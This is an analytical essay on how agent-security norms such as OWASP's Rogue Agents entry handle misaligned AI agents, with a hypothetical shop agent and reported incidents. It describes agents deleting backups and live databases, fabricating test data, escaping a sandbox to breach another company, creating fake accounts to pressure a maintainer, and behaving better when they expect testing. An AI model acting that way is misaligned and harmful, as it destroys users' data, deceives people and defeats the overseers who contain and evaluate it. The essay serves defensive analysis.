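Several of these marks are debatable, especially for misaligned agents. OWASP's list and Microsoft's toolkit get "control" there because a sandbox or a forbidden command can stop an agent without its cooperation. But neither can establish that an agent is misaligned, so they stop only the harmful actions someone thought to forbid. The lethal trifecta rule gets "no" because an agent that reads only trusted text satisfies it but could still leak data for reasons of its own.

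Auto mode's marks depend on counting its classifier as a control, although the classifier is a second AI model that makes mistakes. Auto mode gets "no" for users because the classifier treats their messages as evidence of consent, which gives little protection from an employee who asks for something harmful. Permission prompts count as advice because the software waits for an answer, but a person decides what the answer is.

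The last column is almost empty. OpenAI's seven practices assign duties to the company that runs an agent, but everything else in the table, like most research on permissions, relies on the operator to set the rules and the provider to supply an honest model. This is hard to avoid in rules that companies adopt for themselves. If the online shop's managers wanted to sell customers' addresses, they wouldn't install a check to stop themselves, so the pressure to install one would have to come from a law, a customer or an outside auditor.

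### How far "rogue agents" covers misalignment

OWASP's tenth agentic risk, Rogue Agents, is the practitioners' entry closest to the labs' concern. Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarise it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", none of which requires an attacker.

Accounts of the entry's definition differ. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson from a security company, describes "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, a post by the developer Velida about securing a personal project, quotes OWASP as blaming "misconfiguration, prompt injection, model issues, or compromised components". The word "compromised", which appears in both, suggests an attacker, but misconfiguration and model issues don't require one.

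The difference matters less than it seems, because the entry mainly concerns what an agent does after it starts to go wrong. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's glossary page, explains that an attack can start the change but that the agent's later behaviour makes it rogue. Its list of common patterns includes agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives or that game the measures used to judge them. So the entry covers misalignment without an attacker, but only once it shows in an agent's behaviour. It offers no way to find out, before a company starts using a model, what that model has learned.

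OWASP gives seven groups of remedies. In the wording Velida quotes, companies should keep "comprehensive, immutable and signed audit logs" and confine agents to sandboxes and separate "trust zones" with the least access they need. They should also use watchdog agents to check other agents' behaviour, and have kill switches ready. Snyk adds periodic checks that an agent is still doing its declared job, and human approval before a quarantined agent returns to service.

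Of these, isolation most clearly acts before any harm occurs. Logs, watchdogs and kill switches detect or limit harm. None of the remedies changes the model's aims. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* recommends one step that is closer to the cause, judging an agent on several measures rather than, for example, closed cases alone. Zealynx sells audits for this risk, but following this advice costs nothing.

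Zealynx also criticises the industry for treating misalignment as a problem for the leading labs and security as a matter of prompt injection. Retellings of the entry support this criticism. In Snyk's main scenario, an agent's understanding of its task gradually shifts, but the shift begins with a poisoned document. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* advises companies to watch "for attempts to manipulate or redirect" their agents, which would miss a misaligned agent that nobody had manipulated.

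*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) goes further by making an attacker part of its method of investigation. Drawing on OWASP's list, it assumes that adversaries use indirect prompt injection or a kind of poisoning. It then traces an incident back to its "compromise entry point", the line of code where malicious data came in. This would work well for the email that tricks the shop's agent into revealing Dana Reyes's address, but if the agent had confused two customers with that name, there would be no malicious data to find.

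### The agent that deletes backups

In Nguyen and colleagues' summary, one of OWASP's examples of a rogue agent is one that deletes backups to reduce costs. Suppose the shop spends $1,000 a month on cloud storage, with $500 going to live data, $400 to backups and $100 to old test files, and it tells an agent to cut the bill. The agent looks for large files that nobody has opened recently. Backups fit that description because people open them only after something has gone wrong.

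The shop might first forbid the agent to delete backups:

```
Before the agent calls delete_files:

  The files are backups                    -> DENY
  Nobody has opened the files for 90 days  -> ALLOW
  Anything else                            -> DENY
```

The agent calls `delete_files` on the backups. The policy engine identifies the files as backups, denies the call and logs it. It would do the same whether the agent had misunderstood what the files were for, had learned to optimize only for savings, or was following an attacker's instructions, so the shop doesn't need to know the cause.

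The agent still has its task, however. Cloud storage services commonly let customers choose how long to keep backups. If the agent is allowed to change that setting from 90 days to one, the service will delete the older backups itself, without the agent calling `delete_files`. The shop could forbid that change too, but keeping the backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open would be safer, because the staff wouldn't have to predict every way the agent could delete them.

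Now suppose the staff want the agent to clear out old backups, so they permit some deletions:

```
Before the agent calls delete_files:

  The files are backups over 30 days old   -> ALLOW
  The files are newer backups              -> DENY
```

The agent also saves money by turning off the nightly backup job, which no rule mentions. A month later every remaining backup is more than 30 days old, and the agent deletes them all. The engine allows each deletion, the log is accurate, and the bill falls by $400. The staff find out when the database fails and they have no backup to restore.

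A rule that the shop must always keep its seven newest backups would have left something to recover, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. Among OWASP's other remedies, a watchdog might have detected that new backups had stopped, and people could have used the log to explain the loss afterwards. A kill switch could have stopped the agent but couldn't have restored the files.

### The 65.3% figure

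Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, which helps show how specific such guidance is. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific remedy. OWASP's agentic guidance had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. This is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2, not an average score of 1.96 out of 3, so a framework that offered only minimal guidance on every threat would get 0%.

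| OWASP's score | Threats | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, direct remedy | 28 | 14.5% |
| 2, indirect coverage | 98 | 50.8% |
| 1, minimal guidance | 67 | 34.7% |

The average score was therefore only about 1.80. For most of the threats that count as covered, a developer would still have to work out what to do. For instance, general advice to limit an agent's permissions might count as indirect coverage of the deleted backups, but the shop wouldn't learn from it that turning off the backup job was dangerous.

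The abstract also states that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". That can't be true if coverage has the same meaning there as in the headline figure of 65.3%. The 193 threats fall into nine categories, and a framework that covered less than half of each category would cover less than half of the total. According to a chart caption, no category's average score across all 16 frameworks reached 1.6, and the researchers may have shortened that into a claim about individual frameworks.

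The list of threats is a bigger weakness. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model produce about 1,700 candidates from a long technical description of multi-agent systems. One professional with an Nvidia certificate in agentic AI did the initial expert review, and one person could hardly have checked that many threats in depth. The researchers acknowledge that the threats are plausible but not necessarily flaws in any real product. The percentages therefore measure how well frameworks match a list that an AI model wrote, and they count every threat equally, however likely or harmful it is.

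The prompts also told the model to "reason adversarially", so attackers appear even in threats that don't need one. In the category of non-determinism, the tendency of a model to respond differently to the same input, many of the threats involve someone exploiting the variation. But an agent that handles Dana's request correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday is a problem for the shop even if nobody exploits it. Frameworks did worst in this category, with an average of 1.231. If that result holds up on a better list, current guidance is weakest on the unpredictable behaviour behind many mistakes.

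### How much recorded harm involved an attacker

Records of real events give better evidence about what the norms leave out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, and separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. It counts EchoLeak as a demonstration, for example, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The totals for the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted are as follows.

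| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw that researchers reported responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Of the 81 cases of real harm, 34 (42%) had no attacker. Reports and demonstrations by researchers make up 72% of the records but account for only three cases of harm. A practitioner who follows security research will therefore read mostly about attacks that hurt nobody, which may help explain why OWASP's voters ranked prompt injection so far above its place in the incident record.

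These figures don't measure how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues stress that they collected what people chose to publish, and that the records don't include a count of agents that ran without trouble. The largest share of the records came from a single research site. A second person checked all the labels but could see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure whether two people working independently would choose the same labels. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, though a finding that many failures have no attacker doesn't obviously benefit the company.

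Tests have the same imbalance. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test set for agents, contained an instruction planted by an attacker, so an agent could pass every case and still delete the shop's backups on its own initiative.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents from the access-control vendor Oso, reports that the agent had been told 11 times not to change the code and that it also fabricated test data.

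Checking for the lethal trifecta would not have prevented the deletion, because no untrusted text was involved. The instructions worked like a rule in an instruction file, and the agent ignored them. A policy denying destructive commands on the live database would have stopped the deletion, and a permission prompt would at least have given the user a chance to refuse. Kumar and colleagues note that the agent issued several consequential commands without separate approval for each.

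Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the case under rogue agents, but it also fits their second entry, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. The right category depends on why the agent did it. The false data look like concealment, but a model that has lost track of its task can also invent data, and the public accounts don't establish which happened. The user bore the immediate harm. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company added backups and a one-click way to restore them. These would help users recover from another deletion whatever its cause, provided the agent couldn't delete the backups too.

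### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in OpenAI's security tests. The applicable rule was to keep the models in a sandbox, and OpenAI had one, but the models got out. *Rogue by Design*, an analysis by the security vendor Xygeni, describes the cause as a capable model with a goal, a reward and a gap in its sandbox.

For OpenAI, the event was a failure to contain its own agent, while for Hugging Face it was an attack from outside. Most of the norms in the table are for companies deciding how to run their own agents, so Hugging Face could have followed all of them without affecting OpenAI's agent. It had to rely on ordinary security, which failed because of an unknown flaw.

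The labs' safeguards then hindered the victim's response. According to Xygeni, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial AI services, but the services blocked their requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open model that they ran themselves. The commercial services' safeguards are built on the assumption that a malicious user is the main danger, but in this case the harm came from a model that was running without such limits.

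### Pressure on a software maintainer

That July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Claude Mythos 5 without the model's cyber safeguards and gave the agent internet access. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. The maintainer still had to deal with pressure from the fake accounts.

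The testers had left the agent free to contact people who had not agreed to take part. They could have kept it away from the project with a short list of permitted websites, or by requiring a person to approve any message to an outsider, the same norm the shop might apply to its emails. Neither measure required a new theory of alignment or a better model.

Some researchers object to calling such agents rogue. In Scientific American, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people built these agents to find weaknesses and put them in flawed or permissive environments: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". This is a fair criticism of the word, and it puts responsibility on the testers. It explains the fake accounts less well, since a request to find software flaws isn't a request to deceive a volunteer. Anthropic itself called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty"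 in its assessment of the incident.

The disagreement affects what a lab should do next, because fixing a badly set task is different from fixing a model that is willing to deceive. The maintainer would have needed the same protection that day in either case.

### Whether containment is enough

These cases support the practitioners' main argument, that containment can work whatever the agent's motive. The first backup rule blocks both a mistaken agent and a misaligned one. Companies can also test a containment rule by attempting the forbidden action, whereas nobody can reliably read a model's aims. Google DeepMind includes limits on harm in its agenda for the same reason.

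The argument holds only if the rules forbid the harmful action. The second backup policy failed even though the software worked correctly. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on separating an agent's reasoning from its actions, quotes Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them. The team warned that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Ordinary automation has the same problem. Snyk recounts how a faulty software update in 2012 led the trading firm Knight Capital to lose $440 million in 45 minutes through trades that were all technically valid.

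Snyk proposes a machine-readable statement of an agent's purpose, including the inputs it should use and the outputs it should produce. Software would then reject an action outside that purpose even if the agent's permissions allowed it. For the storage agent, the statement might limit it to old test files. This would work, but it amounts to a narrower permission, and someone still has to foresee where the boundary should be. Snyk acknowledges that few teams have written such a statement. It also recommends checking an agent's results as a whole, for example by regularly testing that the shop can still restore its database. That check is probably more useful here because it would detect the missing backups however they had disappeared.

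Watchdog agents could look for patterns that no rule describes, but they are agents too. Snyk suggests giving them a small job and only the power to raise an alert. If the watchdog uses the same model as the agent it watches, a fault in that model may affect both. Shavit and colleagues raised this problem in relation to many agents failing together.

Containment also depends on testing more than its supporters tend to admit. Companies often decide how much access to give an agent after a trial in which it behaved well. Microsoft's toolkit automates this by giving more power to agents with higher trust scores. If a model behaves better when it expects to be graded, as the o3 experiment suggests some may, a company relying on the trial will set limits that are too loose.

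When the institute replayed the scenario from the British test, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful. An interviewer who relied on those answers would have trusted the model too much. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

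A company can reduce this dependence by limiting an agent according to the worst it could do with its access, regardless of how well it has behaved. The shop would keep its backups out of the agent's reach even after a year of faultless work. This is somewhat inconvenient, and the inconvenience becomes harder to accept as the agent becomes more useful.

Models still inside a lab are harder to govern, partly because the lab is the provider, operator and tester, and decides whether its own sandbox is good enough. It may also need to give a model dangerous abilities in order to measure them, so the advice to grant only what the task requires still allows a great deal. The newest models are the most likely to find an unknown way out of the sandbox, and the lab understands them least. METR's qualified reassurance about Anthropic's July models doesn't extend to stronger ones.

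The shop should still start with containment. Its agent needs only a few tools, and the staff can list most of the serious harms and keep anything irreplaceable out of the agent's reach. A lab testing its strongest model needs containment too, but can rely on it much less. The lab also needs evidence about the model's aims, and someone outside the company should be able to judge whether that evidence and the sandbox are adequate.

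### People outside the agreement

The people harmed in these incidents often had no part in setting the rules. OWASP (2025) credited its agentic list to security researchers, practitioners, "user organizations" and technology providers. Organisations that use agents can therefore speak for themselves, but it's not clear who speaks for Dana Reyes, who never chose to have an agent read her order history, or for the owner of a website that somebody else's agent breaks into.

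Even a harmless request to an AI agent can affect an outsider. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. A permission prompt protects the person who answers it. A user in this position might happily approve a step that gets him into the class, but the prompt doesn't ask the company running the booking system for permission.

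Open-source maintainers can publish a policy on AI contributions, but agents rarely open it unless reminded. Maintainers can reject bad code after it arrives, but only the company running the agent can stop the agent from sending it or creating false accounts.

Small firms have a say in principle, since OWASP's meetings are open, but the remedies suit organisations with security staff. Velida's project, an agent that answers questions about one person's health data, shows what a single developer can manage. The agent had three layers of logs and an identity that Velida could disable in seconds. The logs were not tamper-proof, and there were no automatic alerts or watchdog, so somebody would have to notice a problem and run a command.

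Velida's best and simplest protection was that all 12 of the agent's tools were read-only. A small firm can copy that choice without a security team, but it won't prevent leaks or bad health advice, and it won't work for an agent whose job is to make changes.

Companies could protect outsiders with the tools they already have. A company could include other people's systems and time among the things its threat model protects, and use a gateway that lets an agent log in, post or send messages only where the owner of the service permits it. This would change almost nothing for the shop's support agent, which already writes only to customers. It would restrict a research agent that browses the web much more, and the agent's operator would have to accept those restrictions for the benefit of people who aren't its customers.
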